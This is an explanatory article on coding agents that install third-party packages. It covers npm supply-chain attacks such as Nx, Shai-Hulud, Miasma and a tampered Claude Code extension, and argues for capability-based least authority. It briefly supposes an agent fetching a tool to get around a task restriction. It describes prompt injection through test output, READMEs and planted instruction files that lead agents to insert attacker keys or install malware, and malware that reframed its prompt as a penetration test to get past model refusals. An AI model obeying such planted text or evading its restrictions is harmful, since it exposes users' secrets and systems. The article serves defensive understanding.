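# Coding agents that fetch and run third-party code under least authority

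## What happens when a coding agent adds a dependency?

A coding agent is a language model that works in a loop to finish a programming task. It reads and edits files, runs commands and installs software, often without human supervision between steps. Much of the software it installs is written by strangers, who publish their code as packages in public registries such as npm for JavaScript and PyPI for Python. A package that a project needs is called a dependency, and since packages need other packages, adding one dependency usually brings in further, transitive dependencies. An agent that adds a dependency therefore puts code on the machine that its user has probably never read. Under ordinary defaults, that code runs with the same access to files, network and programs as the agent's own commands. Capability-based security, a family of designs in which code can act only through the specific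 references it receives, is one way to narrow that access.

### The agent loop

A language model only produces text. An ordinary program around it, called the harness, uses some of that text as instructions to run tools. *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* (Bolin, 2026) describes how this works in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The harness assembles a prompt from the user's request, some standing instructions and a list of available tools, and sends it to the model. The model returns either a message for the user, which ends the turn, or a request for a tool call, such as running a command that lists the files in a folder. The harness executes any tool call, appends the output to the prompt and queries the model again. A single turn can include hundreds of tool calls.

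The harness carries out the actions that the model proposes. *Authority Is Not a String* (Bouras, Dai and Mechtaev, 2026) sorts the possible effects into reading files, writing files and executing shell commands, and the last is by far the broadest. One unrestricted command can reach the network, read secrets, rewrite a project's history or install packages, all with the privileges of the person who started the agent.

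### An example: invoices for a web shop

Suppose the owner of a small web shop asks an agent to add PDF invoices. The shop runs on Node.js, which runs JavaScript outside a browser. The agent searches the project, finds nothing that can produce a PDF, and proposes an `npm install` command for a suitable package. That package depends on 30 others, so the command installs 31 packages in total.

The code only has to read the shop's invoice templates and some fonts, and write finished invoices into one output folder. One of the 31 packages contains native code, written in a language like C++, which a compiler must turn into machine instructions during installation. Once installed, none of the packages needs the network.

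Thirty-one packages is a small number for a JavaScript project. *Pinning Is Futile* (2025) reports that the median GitHub project using npm has 11 direct and 150 transitive dependencies in production, or 23 direct and 848 transitive ones when development tools are included. Java projects grow in the same way. *How Deep Does Your Dependency Tree Go?* (2025) describes one that declares 8 packages and receives more than 100 others.

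It is less clear how often agents add dependencies. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 changes that agents had proposed to software projects. Of these, 29.5% imported a library, but only 1.3%, roughly 350, added a new dependency. This probably understates how often agents install packages, because a proposed change doesn't include packages that the agent tried and dropped. The agents in the sample are also older than today's.

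### From a name to running code

The command in the example starts a package manager, here also called npm, which works through the following steps.

1. It resolves names to versions. For the package in the command, npm looks up which versions the registry holds and picks one that fits. It then does the same for everything that package depends on, and for their dependencies, until the list of 31 is complete.
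2. It downloads each package as a compressed archive and unpacks it into a folder named `node_modules` inside the project. If a package includes command-line programs, npm links them so that other scripts can call them by name.
3. It runs install scripts, small programs inside a package that prepare it for use. According to npm's *scripts* documentation, npm passes the script's text to the system shell, so a script can start any executable file and need not be JavaScript. A package that has a build file called `binding.gyp` and no install script of its own gets a compile command by default, and this is how the native package in the example builds itself. Since version 12, which GitHub announced in *npm install-time security and GAT bypass2fa deprecation* (2026), npm skips both unless the project has explicitly allowed them.
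4. It writes the lockfile, which records the exact version of every package and a hash, a short fingerprint of the contents. A later installation from the same lockfile fetches the same 31 packages, byte for byte.

The packages' main code has not run at this point, because installation unpacks a package's modules without loading them. In *Blocking Install Scripts Is Not a Silver Bullet*, the Node.js company NodeSource calls this one of the most misunderstood parts of Node.js security. When a program first imports a module, Node.js executes the module's file from top to bottom, before the program calls any of its functions. An attacker who controls a package can therefore add a few lines to the end of a file that the program already imports, and those lines will run without an install script.

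With an agent, the two moments tend to be close together. After installing the package, the agent writes a function that fills in an invoice, then runs the shop's tests to check it. The tests import the function, the function imports the PDF package, and that package imports whichever of the other 30 packages it uses. Bouras and colleagues point to the same effect in Python, where the test program pytest imports the modules of the project under test. An agent allowed to run the tests can therefore, in practice, run whatever code the tests load. The code can run again when the owner deploys the shop, this time on a server that handles real customers.

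### Authority, ambient authority and least authority

Security researchers use the word "authority" for everything a piece of code can cause to happen, directly or through other code. *The Structure of Authority* (Miller, Tulloh and Shapiro, 2005) distinguishes it from permission, which covers only direct access. For example, one of the 31 packages might be permitted only to write inside the project folder on the owner's laptop. It could still add a line to the shop's checkout code. When the owner deployed the shop a week later, that line would run on the server, where it could reach the customer database. The package's authority would therefore include access to customers' addresses, even though it never had permission to read them.

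Ambient authority is authority that code has merely because of who runs it. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller, Yee and Shapiro, 2003) illustrates it with the way Unix programs open files. A program calls the function `open()` with a file name and no credential, and the system allows or refuses the request based on the user account the program runs under. The paper compares this to a building without keys, where each door opens by itself for anyone it recognizes. The software company Agoric gives an example closer to the web shop, a JavaScript function that only adds an exclamation mark to the end of a piece of text. Under Node.js, the package containing that function could also read the user's Bitcoin wallet and send the private keys to a stranger, because any code can access files and the network. The line of code that calls the function would look the same whether or not the package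 did this.

These writers propose the principle of least authority, under which code gets only the authority its job needs. It descends from the principle of least privilege, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in 1975 in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. *The Structure of Authority* illustrates least authority with the card game Solitaire, which has to draw in its own window, receive the player's clicks and write to a single score file. A corrupted Solitaire limited to that authority could spoil the game or misreport the score. Ordinary operating systems give it the player's full authority, so it could also delete the player's files or search the player's email.

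The authority a job needs depends partly on how the program receives the request. The same paper compares two Unix commands that can each copy a file. The command `cp` receives two file names as text, so it must be able to open any file the user might name. The command `cat`, used with shell redirection, receives two files that the shell has already opened, and it needs no other access to the file system. The PDF package in the example works like `cp` because the shop passes it the names of templates, fonts and an output folder, and the package opens them itself. The least authority it needs is therefore read access to the templates and fonts, plus write access to the output folder.

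### What the 31 packages can reach

Node.js' *Security* policy sets out a threat model that treats all code Node.js runs as trusted, including dependencies from the npm registry. Such code "inherits all the privileges of the execution user". Because the code is trusted, a malicious package does not count as a flaw in Node.js, however much damage it does.

Node.js has a flag, `--permission`, that restricts access to files, the network and other resources. It is off by default, and it applies to the whole process, so it cannot let the PDF package read fonts while denying that access to another package. The Node.js *Permissions* documentation compares the flag to a seat belt for trusted code and offers no guarantee against malicious code.

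The table compares what the invoice job needs with the defaults on a typical developer machine, where the agent runs under the developer's own account with no sandbox (an enforced boundary on what a process can reach).

| Resource | What the invoice job needs | What any of the 31 packages can reach when its code runs |
|---|---|---|
| Reading files | Templates and fonts | Every file the developer can open, including other projects, SSH keys and login tokens for cloud services and registries |
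| Writing files | One output folder | Every file the developer can change, including the shop's source code, the shell's startup files and the agent's own instruction files |
| Network | Nothing once installed | Any internet address, and services on the local network such as a test database |
| Other programs | A compiler, once, for one package | Any program the developer can start, including git and cloud tools that are already logged in |
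| Environment variables | None | All variables of the process, which often include passwords and access keys |

The right-hand column is the same for all 31. A small helper package four levels down the tree, whose name the shop's owner has never seen, has as much authority as the PDF package. Using that authority takes little skill. NodeSource gives an example payload of about twenty lines that looks up the user's name, collects the environment variables, sends both to a remote server and then deletes itself from the package's file.

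The operating system still protects some things, such as other people's accounts and files that only an administrator may change. This protection is of limited use on a developer's machine. Gumbley and Ryan note in *Coding Assistants Threaten the Software Supply Chain* that developers need elevated privileges to do their work, and that an intruder can move from a developer's machine to the production systems the developer maintains.

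### Who has gained what?

Whether adding a dependency expands the agent's powers depends on what the agent could already do. If it could run any command under the developer's account, installing the package gave it access to no new files. It gained working PDF code, which it could perhaps have written itself with more time. However, an agent that may edit the shop's files but not run commands can still add a dependency, which will later run in the tests or on the server with authority the agent never had.

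The people behind the packages have gained more clearly, because none of them could run code on this machine before the installation and now all of them can. Each update the shop accepts gives them another chance to do so. *Stdlib or Third-Party?* (2026) uses the number of maintainer accounts in a dependency tree as one measure of a project's exposure, on the grounds that an intruder who takes over any one of them could inject code into every project downstream. Anyone who steals a maintainer's password therefore gains the same ability.

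Harm can come from a malicious package whose code steals or destroys data as soon as it runs. It can also come from a well-intentioned agent that follows planted instructions to install or run something. Or the agent itself can misbehave, for instance by fetching a tool to get around a restriction on its task.

Planted text of this kind, which the model takes for an instruction, is known as prompt injection. It can appear in a file, web page or tool output. The agent loop makes this possible because the harness appends whatever a tool returns to the same prompt that holds the user's request. Bouras and colleagues list the places where such text can enter, including a project's README file, the instruction files that agents load automatically, comments in source code and the output of commands. In their opening example, a test file that may have come in through a compromised dependency prints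 an official-looking notice during a test run. The notice reads that a signing key has changed and that the agent should paste the new one into the shop's login code. The new key belongs to the attacker, who can then forge logins. The test file makes no network request itself and only prints the text that leads the agent to edit the source with its own permission. A package's README can carry the same notice, which reaches the model as soon as the agent opens the file to learn how the package works, even if no code from the package ever runs.

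## What has gone wrong when agents install or recommend packages?

Most of the well-documented attacks of 2025 and 2026 began when attackers gained the ability to publish under names people already trusted, not when an agent chose badly. The malicious releases ran whether a developer, a build server or a coding agent installed them. Several of these attacks also involved agents in other ways. Malware used them to search for secrets and hid in their settings folders, and one attack arrived as a tampered copy of an agent's editor extension.

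Much of the evidence comes from security companies, such as Wiz, Socket and Tenable, that sell products to address the problem and benefit when it looks large. Nx and Cursor, which published accounts of attacks on themselves, have the opposite incentive.

### Nx, August 2025

Nx, a build system that compiles and tests large software projects, is installed about six million times a week. On 26 August 2025 attackers published malicious versions of several Nx packages to npm, where they stayed for four hours. Strumpflohner's *S1ngularity*, the account from the company behind Nx, traces the attack to a pull request, a proposed change that any outsider can submit. An automatic check on GitHub inserted each pull request's title into a shell command without cleaning it first. The attacker put shell commands in a title, and the check ran them with its own access to the Nx repository.

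Those commands obtained a GitHub token that could write to the repository. The attacker used this token to create a branch containing a malicious script and start the project's publishing workflow on that branch. The workflow had access to Nx's npm token, so the script could read the npm token and send it out. The attacker then published to npm without going through Nx's release process.

Each malicious version carried a post-install script. According to Wiz's *s1ngularity*, the script ran only on Linux and macOS and searched for cryptocurrency wallets, SSH keys, GitHub and npm tokens, and files containing passwords. It had the authority of whoever started the installation, who in the invoice example would be the shop's owner.

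The script also checked for the AI command-line tools Claude, Gemini and Amazon Q. It ran any it found with approval requests switched off and prompted them to list files that might hold secrets. It then used the victim's GitHub program, which was already logged in, to create a public repository and upload the results. The attacker needed no server, and the traffic went to a site that developers use routinely.

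Wiz's *s1ngularity's Aftermath* reports that more than 1,700 users had secrets leaked, including over 2,000 distinct ones that still worked. Almost 90% of the leaked GitHub tokens remained valid more than a day after GitHub had removed the repositories. Attackers used leaked tokens to publish over 6,700 private repositories from at least 480 accounts.

The AI tools contributed little to this. About half of the victims had at least one of them installed, but many copies lacked working credentials or credit. Claude refused almost a quarter of the requests because the attacker had changed the prompt to present the search as a penetration test. Almost a quarter of the Gemini attempts failed because the tool could, by default, work only inside the project folder. Overall, the AI search produced data in under a quarter of cases, and Wiz found fewer than 100 valid secrets in the 20,000 files the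 search uploaded. The script's ordinary code had already collected the tokens from the places where developers usually keep them.

Gemini's folder limit is more useful to a defender than a model's refusal because it applied whatever the prompt contained. A refusal depends on how the attacker words the request, and the attacker tried three wordings within hours. Today's models would probably search a disk more competently than those of August 2025, so the low success rate offers little reassurance.

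Malware that calls an AI tool also seems to be rare. Unit 42's *The State of AI-Enabled Malware August 2026* (2026) covers 405 samples collected by researchers at the security company Palo Alto Networks. All used AI in some way, if only by borrowing an AI brand. Only 12 had appeared on machines running the company's protection software. Most of the 405 were proofs of concept, security tests or samples that researchers had submitted. The count of 12 covers only the company's customers, but a vendor has little reason to understate it.

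### Shai-Hulud and its successors

Like the Nx malware, the Shai-Hulud worm, which appeared on npm in September 2025, stole npm tokens, but it also used them to spread. When it found a maintainer's token, it published infected versions of that maintainer's other packages, and those versions repeated the process on the next machines. Datadog Security Labs' *Learnings from recent npm supply chain compromises* (2025) counts more than 500 compromised packages across three incidents, including Nx, by the end of October 2025.

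New versions followed in 2026. Unit 42 lists two campaigns in April, two waves in May and an attack on 1 June that used malware named Miasma. It attributes the May waves to the group TeamPCP, but says copycats have made later attacks harder to attribute. Amazon links the surge in attacks on open-source packages to a North Korean group, according to Udinmwen's *Amazon warns AI is giving North Korean hackers a dangerous advantage* (2026).

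Miasma is the best documented of these worms. Microsoft (2026) found it in more than 90 versions of 32 packages that belong to Red Hat's cloud services. The attackers published these versions through Red Hat's own automated release pipeline, so the packages carried authentic provenance, a signed record of the source code and build process behind a package. In the Nx attack, missing provenance had been the clue that something was wrong. Tenable traces the Miasma campaign to a developer's stolen credential, which had been in the logs of password-stealing malware for seven weeks before anyone used it.

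A preinstall script started the infection as soon as someone ran `npm install`, even if the infected package was a transitive dependency. The script downloaded Bun, a different program for running JavaScript, and used it to run the main payload, which helped it avoid tools that watch only Node.js. What happened next depended on the machine:

- On a developer's computer, the malware took SSH keys, the saved logins of command-line tools, browser data and wallets. It also checked whether stolen Anthropic keys worked, including those in a settings file that Claude Code keeps in the user's home folder.
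- On a build server, it read secrets directly from the memory of the process that runs the build, where the usual masking in logs does not apply. It also gave itself administrator rights.

Like the Nx malware, it uploaded what it found to a public repository under the victim's GitHub account. It then looked for other packages the victim maintained, exchanged the build server's identity token for permission to publish, and released infected versions with forged provenance. It also planted a decoy token with a warning in its name that revoking it would wipe the owner's computer. Revoking it could trigger a command that deletes the home folder.

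If the owner of the web shop also maintained a small npm package, one infected dependency among the 31 could have been enough to publish malware in the owner's name. The invoice job didn't need permission to publish, but the worm would have found the credentials to do so in a file on the same laptop.

Miasma also reached coding agents more directly. Microsoft observed it running its second stage from a folder called `.claude/`, the name Claude Code uses for project settings. Tenable reports that a wave on 5 June left files aimed at Claude Code, Cursor, Gemini CLI and the editor VS Code, so that the malware could persist outside the package. Deleting the infected package does not remove these files, and a settings file can start a program, as a later section explains. Four days after that wave, someone published what appears to be the worm's full source code, and Dataminr, another security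 company, counted 15 coding agents among the worm's targets.

Attackers used the same method again in October. dasTECHNO's *npm-Wurm testmetest* (2026), a German news report that draws on the security company JFrog, describes a worm that took over 42 GitHub repositories belonging to 11 owners. The worm started through Claude Code, Gemini, Cursor or VS Code, so a developer who opened one of the repositories in any of these tools could run the malware without installing a package.

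Other attacks changed how their code first runs. One Miasma wave, which Security Boulevard (2026) describes in a report from the software company Sonatype, used the build file `binding.gyp` instead of relying only on install scripts. That file triggers the same default compile command that the native package in the invoice example needs. The attackers behind indexed-btree, a package with millions of recorded downloads, put the loader in the package's ordinary code so that it didn't need to run during installation, as The Hacker News reports in *Malicious npm Package indexed-btree Hid Its Loader in Runtime Code Before Removal* (2026). The defaults in npm 12 would block the `binding.gyp` method but not the one in indexed-btree.

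The attacks continued through the summer and autumn, though their size is uncertain. In August, a worm called ChainDrop hit more than 400 packages with two billion monthly installs, according to Muncaster's *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (2026). On the same day, TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages* reported the higher count in its title, which came from the security company Aikido. These figures are not enough to tell how many machines ran the malware, because monthly installs include clean versions.

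Later that month attackers published ten malicious versions of the package OpenAPI React Query Codegen. All ten had valid provenance, as Socket found in *OpenAPI React Query Codegen Compromised in Mini Shai-Hulud npm Supply Chain Attack* (2026). In September an old Shai-Hulud payload reappeared in four releases after 111 days. It got past npm's malware scanning even though researchers had already documented it, according to Woollacott's *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (2026). In October another package, tensorlake, was infected, as The Hacker News reported in *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026).

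### The tampered Claude Code extension

On 29 October 2026, the extension marketplace of Cursor, an AI code editor, distributed a malicious copy of a coding agent's own extension. Attackers had altered the extension that connects Cursor to Anthropic's agent Claude Code. The marketplace served the altered copy for about 11 hours, and Cursor estimates that at most 5,000 users could have received it. Anthropic had not published this copy, and Open VSX, the registry that supplies Cursor's marketplace, never held it.

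Cursor's *An update on our recent security incident* traces the attack back to agent traces, which are logs of what coding agents did and what their tools returned. Cursor had given Fireworks, a company that trained and ran models for it, a key to a store of these logs. An attacker obtained the key and copied the logs, a small number of which contained passwords or access keys that nobody had removed. The attacker used these to get into some of Cursor's internal tools, found more credentials there, and used one to replace the extension in the marketplace's cache.

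When an agent prints a configuration file, any password in it becomes part of the conversation, a risk particular to agents. If a company keeps the conversation for training, the password can remain stored after the task is over and end up with another firm.

The extension ran with the authority of the person using the editor. According to Cursor's *Security notice*, it collected the computer's name, the user's name, the public IP address and the names of environment variables, though not their values. It added the attacker's key to the machine's list of authorized SSH keys. It also tried to turn on the SSH service and open a tunnel to the attacker's server, with background scripts that retried about once a minute.

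Turning on the service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most machines, and the attacker's code also contained errors. Cursor concludes that the attacker could not have logged in to those machines. The limit on the user's account therefore prevented the most serious outcome, but it did not stop the extension from sending data out or changing the user's files. The background scripts also kept running after a user uninstalled the extension.

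### Packages that do not exist

In all of these attacks, the victim asked for a real product and received a malicious copy. An agent can also ask for the wrong package, sometimes because an attacker has planted instructions for it to read. *A backdoored extension and malicious instruction files in AI coding tools* (2026) relays a report by the company Forever Security about an instruction file in a Downloads folder that was written to make Codex install a malicious package. Such an attacker doesn't need a maintainer's password, because the agent installs the package with its own permissions.

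Language models also sometimes invent package names. In *We Have a Package for You!*, Spracklen and colleagues (2025) had 16 models produce 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code, then checked whether the packages the models named existed. On average, at least 5.2% of the names from commercial models and 21.7% of those from open models were invented. In total, the models invented 205,474 different names.

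An attacker can exploit invented package names by registering one and waiting for a model to produce it again. To test how often the names recur, the researchers reran 500 prompts that had led to invented names, ten times each. They found that 43% of the invented names came up in all ten runs and 39% never came up again. The names that recur reliably are the useful ones for an attacker, who can find them by asking the same model ordinary questions.

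The percentages are out of date, because they come from models from 2024 or earlier that answered without the tools current agents have. An agent that tries to install a nonexistent package gets an error and can look for another. But if an attacker has already registered the name, the installation succeeds and the agent sees no sign of a mistake.

A case from early 2026 shows that people follow bad recommendations too. The editors Cursor, Windsurf and Trae are built on VS Code and had inherited its list of recommended extensions. According to CyberMaterial, some of those extensions did not exist in Open VSX, the registry these editors use, so anyone could register their names. The security company Koi registered the name of a supposed PostgreSQL database extension and uploaded a harmless placeholder. Developers installed it more than 500 times, according to Cybersecurity Help's *AI-powered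 VS Code forks expose developers to extension supply chain risks*. Cursor, Windsurf and Google have since released fixes. The recommendation came from a fixed list, not from a model, and users trusted it because it appeared in their editor.

There is less evidence about the real packages that agents choose. In Twist and Zhang's study of changes proposed by agents, three quarters of the changes that added a dependency also specified a version. Specifying a version helps protect against a malicious release that appears later, provided that the project also fixes the versions of its transitive dependencies, but it doesn't help if the chosen version is already malicious. The study did not compare agents with human developers doing the same tasks, so the figure does not show whether agents choose older or more vulnerable versions than people do.

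### What agents add to the risk

Any developer faces stolen publishing accounts, malicious install scripts and packages that can read every file. In 2018, long before coding agents, a new maintainer of the npm package event-stream added a dependency that stole from Bitcoin wallets. Weaknesses in the registry also affect everyone. *npm Trusted Publishing flaw left 1,500 packages open to attackers* (Adebayo, 2026) describes one in npm's system for publishing without stored passwords.

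Agents probably make some of these risks worse by installing packages more often. The malicious Nx versions were available for four hours and the altered extension for eleven. A developer who updates packages once a week would usually miss a release that brief, while an agent that installs packages many times a day has more chances to download it. The Nx reports have no figure that shows how much this matters. Wiz counted victims who had AI tools, not installations that agents started.

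An agent that installs a package without reading its page can miss signs of an invented or misspelled name that a person might notice, such as the package being a day old and having no users. Reading the page would not have helped with the Nx or Red Hat packages, whose pages were genuine.

An agent and the developer whose account it uses have mostly the same credentials within reach. The agent adds its own access keys, which Miasma looked for, and its session logs, which Cursor's attacker used to get in. It can also act on text it reads, so a file that a person would ignore may be enough to start an installation.

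### The authority each attack needed

The table separates what the malicious code used on the victim's machine from what the attacker needed to publish it. Of the four kinds of authority in the table, the invoice job needs only a single use of install-time execution.

| Attack | Install-time execution | Reading credentials | Network egress | Permission to publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nx, August 2025 | Yes, a post-install script | Yes, tokens, keys and environment variables | Yes, to GitHub through the victim's own login | The attacker used Nx's stolen npm token; the malware itself published no packages |
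| Miasma in Red Hat's packages, June 2026 | Yes, a preinstall script | Yes, on developers' computers and build servers | Yes, to download Bun and to upload secrets to GitHub | Needed twice: Red Hat's pipeline to begin, and each victim's publishing rights to spread |
| Claude Code extension, October 2026 | No, the code ran as part of the extension | No, it took only the names of environment variables, but it did change the list of accepted SSH keys | Yes, to the attacker's server | The attacker used a stolen credential for the marketplace's cache |
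| Registering an invented package name | Optional, since the code can also run on import | Only if the attacker wants secrets | Needed to download the package, and to send out anything it steals | An ordinary registry account is enough |

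## What is a capability, and does fetching code add authority?

A capability is an unforgeable reference that both names a resource and permits its use. A program can read the fonts in a folder if it holds a capability to that folder, and otherwise cannot even request them. The Nx script could search a developer's whole disk because it ran under the developer's account. In a capability system, it could have searched only the folders for which it held capabilities.

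*Robust Composition* (Miller, 2006) traces the idea of a capability to a 1965 MIT design for computers that many people shared at once. In that design, every computation had a list of capabilities. Each entry pointed to an object, such as a block of memory, and specified whether the computation could read, write or execute it. A computation referred to objects by their position in the list, so it could not name anything missing from the list.

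The MIT design also covered testing code that probably has bugs, a case close to running a downloaded package. A debugger could create a second computation with a separate capability list, copy some of its own capabilities into that list, and run the suspect code there. It could pass on a capability in a weaker form, for example without the right to write, but could not pass on any capability it did not hold.

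Saltzer and Schroeder define a capability as an unforgeable ticket which proves that whoever presents it may use the object it names. They contrast this with an access control list, which is attached to each object and names the people who may use it. Unix file permissions are a simple form of such a list. The difference between capabilities and access control lists becomes clear when one program works for several people, although the two can look like the same information sorted by holder or by object.

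### The compiler that overwrote the billing records

*The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident from about 1977 at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Customers could run a compiler kept in a directory called SYSX and name a file to receive its debugging output. Tymshare had changed the compiler to collect statistics about which language features people used and write them to a file called STAT, also in SYSX. To allow this, Tymshare gave the compiler a "home files license", which let it write to any file in its own directory.

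SYSX also contained the company's billing file, BILL. A customer learned this name and gave it to the compiler as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system to open the file for writing. The operating system allowed this because the compiler had its license, and the debugging output replaced the billing records.

The compiler had authority from two sources, the customer who ran it and the license from Tymshare. It needed the license to write the statistics and should have used only the customer's authority to write the debugging output. But a request to open a file contained only a name, so the compiler couldn't specify which authority it was using. Hardy calls a program in this position a confused deputy, because it misuses its own authority while acting for someone else.

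Hardy goes through the obvious repairs:

- The compiler could reject file names in other directories. Customers had good reasons to send output there, however.
- It could reject names in SYSX. When programmers wrote the output code, nobody had yet invented that name, and some customers might have had legitimate access to files in the directory.
- It could reject the name BILL. Other files in SYSX were sensitive too, and somebody would have to update the compiler whenever a new one appeared.

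Tymshare added a system call that let a program switch between its two authorities. Some programs soon needed more than two, and files weren't the only resource that needed protection. The last time Hardy wrote down the rules for opening a file, they contained fourteen "ands" and "ors".

A stricter permission list would not have solved the problem either. If Tymshare had replaced the license with permission to write only to STAT in that directory, BILL would have been safe, but a customer could still have destroyed the statistics by naming STAT as the destination. The compiler must write to STAT to do its job, so no workable permission list could prevent this mistake.

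With capabilities, Tymshare would give the compiler a capability to STAT in advance, and each customer would pass it a capability to the file for debugging output. The compiler would use the first to write statistics and the second to write debugging output. A customer without access to BILL could not pass a capability to it, and typing the file's name would have no effect.

The Unix command `cat` already works this way when the shell opens its files. Lecture slides from the University of Texas, also titled *The Confused Deputy*, apply the same method to Hardy's compiler. A small launcher program opens the debugging file and passes it to the compiler.

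The web shop could have the same problem with a non-malicious PDF package. If the shop names each invoice file after an order reference that the customer types, a customer could type a path to the shop's checkout code, and the package would overwrite that code using the shop's authority. If the shop opened the output file itself and passed the open file to the package, the customer's text would no longer determine where the package writes.

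Capabilities make such mistakes easier to avoid but cannot rule them out. *Capability Myths Demolished* (Miller et al.) compares a careless program to a person who tries every key on the ring until a door opens. A compiler that tried each of its capabilities in turn would be as prone to these mistakes as Tymshare's was.

### Four ways to obtain a capability

What a capability system can guarantee depends on how capabilities spread. Miller sets out the rules for the object-capability model, in which the system consists of objects, each made up of code and references to other objects. The references form a graph, with an arrow from each holder to what it holds. An object can affect another only by sending a message along one of its arrows. It can acquire a reference in four ways:

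1. By initial conditions: it already held the reference when the system started. The coding agent might begin its session with a capability to the shop's project folder.
2. By parenthood: an object that creates another receives a reference to it, at first the only one in existence. An agent that loads the PDF package gets a reference to the running package in this way.
3. By endowment: the creator can equip the new object with references that the creator already holds. The agent could load the package with access to the fonts.
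4. By introduction: an object that holds references to two others can send one of them a reference to the other. The agent could later pass the package a new logo.

Introduction works only if the sender holds both references. Unconnected parts of the graph therefore stay separate, which Miller summarizes as "only connectivity begets connectivity". Neither knowing a file's name nor running under a particular user account gives access to the file.

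These rules hold only if the programming language blocks other ways for objects to get references or communicate. C++ breaks them because a program can turn an ordinary number into a reference to memory. Standard Java breaks them too, partly because objects can communicate through shared global variables without holding references to each other.

### Weaker and temporary access

The agent may hold read and write access to the whole project folder, while the PDF package only needs to read the templates. Making a weaker capability from a stronger one is called attenuation. To do this, the agent creates an object that holds the folder capability but only allows reading templates, and gives the package a reference to that object. The package has no reference to the folder itself, so it cannot bypass the restriction.

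Access is harder to revoke than to grant, because once a program holds a capability, nobody else can remove it from the program's list. Programmers can still arrange revocation in advance, using a method that goes back to work by David Redell in 1974. Some researchers have called revocation infeasible, but Miller and colleagues call that a myth, citing this method.

Suppose the agent wants the package with native code to have access to a compiler only during installation. The agent creates a forwarding object and a switch that controls it, then gives the forwarder to the package's build program and keeps the switch. While the switch is on, the forwarder passes every message on to the compiler. When the build is finished, the agent turns the switch off. The build program still holds a capability to the forwarder, but the forwarder no longer does anything. If the build program has given the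 forwarder to other code, that code loses access to the compiler at the same time.

This fails if the object behind the forwarder sends back a direct reference to itself, which the recipient could then keep. Miller's remedy is a membrane, which wraps every capability that passes through it, in either direction, in another forwarder controlled by the same switch. Data needs no wrapping because revocation can't take back information that a program has already read, such as a customer list that the package has copied.

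If the forwarder runs on another machine and the connection fails, the message that turns it off may never arrive. Miller suggests a forwarder that switches itself off after losing contact for a set time, which limits how long the unwanted access can last.

### Permission and authority

Forwarders and filters make it harder to find out who can do what. The PDF package in the example has permission to use one small object but not the project folder. It can still read the templates, because the small object reads them on request. A list of everyone with permission to use the folder would therefore leave the package out. Miller points out that such a list becomes useless even without attackers or accidents, simply because programmers follow good security practice.

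An analysis of authority has to include these indirect routes. One method is to follow every arrow in the graph and assume that each object will pass on anything it can. This never misses a route, but it produces false alarms because it treats the read-only filter as if it might hand over the whole folder. Miller prefers to account for how a few trusted objects behave. Somebody then has to read those objects' code carefully, which is realistic when the code is short. Miller's version of the forwarder and its switch, for example, takes under twenty lines.

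### What loading a package adds

These rules lead to the claim that a fetched package can reach nothing that the agent loading it couldn't already reach. Let C be the set of capabilities that the agent holds. The agent loads a package p and gives it an endowment E of capabilities from C or weaker versions of them. Let reach(C) be everything that code starting with C could affect by sending messages, including through any capabilities it receives in reply, and let reach(E) be the same for E. In these terms, the claim is that reach(E) lies within reach(C).

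1. When p starts, it holds exactly E. This requires what Miller calls loader isolation: the loader gives new code only what the caller supplies, and gives the caller the only reference to the result.
2. After that, p can create objects of its own, but it can equip them only with references it already holds.
3. It can also receive references by introduction. If they come from the agent, they come from what the agent can already reach.
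4. They might also come from an object in E that replies to a message from p. The agent could have sent the same message and received the same reply, since it could use the same object.

Miller's account of loaders also supports the claim. A program can load new code by interpreting it, which means reading the instructions one at a time and carrying out each with the references in E. An agent that did this would perform all of the package's actions itself, with access it had from the start. A loader built into the system runs the code faster but must not let it do anything it couldn't do under the interpreter, so fetching code adds behavior but no authority.

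For the invoice job, E contains three capabilities: reading the templates, reading the fonts and writing to the output folder. The PDF package can divide these further when it loads its dependencies. A font parser needs the font data, and a helper that pads text with spaces needs no capabilities. The same argument applies at each level, so a package four levels down can reach at most what the package above it could. None of the 31 packages can reach the owner's SSH keys, the environment variables or the network.

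Under ambient authority, p starts with E and also with A, everything that the user's account can reach. The agent can choose E as carefully as it likes and p still gets A. Whether this goes beyond the agent's own authority depends on the agent:

| Setup | What the agent can reach | What the PDF package can reach | Does loading it add authority? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ambient authority, and the agent can run any command | Everything the developer's account can reach | The same | No |
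| Ambient authority, and the agent can only edit project files, which the developer then tests | The project files | Everything the developer's account can reach | Yes |
| Capabilities | C | Templates, fonts and the output folder | No |

In the first row, loading the package adds no authority, yet 31 packages by strangers can now read the owner's SSH keys. The argument would also hold for a capability system in which the agent passed all of C to every package. It shows only that a package can do no more damage than the agent could have done itself, which is little protection when the agent has broad access. The owner is safer in the third row because the agent can choose a small E and the system enforces that choice.

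### Code that brings its own authority

The argument depends on p starting with E and nothing else, and there are several ways in which this can fail.

The loader may give code authority that the caller did not provide. Miller calls a name in the code a "magic name" if the loader connects it to a source of such authority. Java does this with some of its system classes, which is one reason Miller does not count it as an object-capability language. Similarly, Node.js code that loads the built-in module `fs` receives functions for reading and writing files, even if the program that imported the code did not give it file access.

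A package can also contain a password or access key. In the object-capability model a key is only data, but many online services give access to anyone who knows it. Suppose the agent lets a package connect to GitHub and nowhere else. An attacker could hide a token for their own GitHub account in the package's code, and the package could use it to upload customer data to a private repository that the agent could not write to. Here the package does reach something outside reach(C). In the invoice job the token would be useless, because the package has no network access.

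Some packages send most of their work to a server. Miller illustrates the difference between local code and a remote service with a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer can see that no wires come out of the case, so the calculator can't send financial data back to the manufacturer. If the manufacturer offers the same calculations on a website, the buyer can't check what the website is connected to. A PDF package that relied on its maker's server would need network access, and confining the package wouldn't limit what the server did with the invoices.

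A package may also use a helper program that has its own privileges. Tymshare's compiler was such a helper, since its license let customers cause writes they could not have made themselves. A background service that runs with administrator rights is a modern equivalent. If the agent gives a package a capability to such a service, the package's authority includes everything the service will do on request. If the package instead prompts the owner for an administrator password to install a new service, and the owner enters it, the owner has granted authority that neither the agent nor the package had before.

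### Old authority, new behavior

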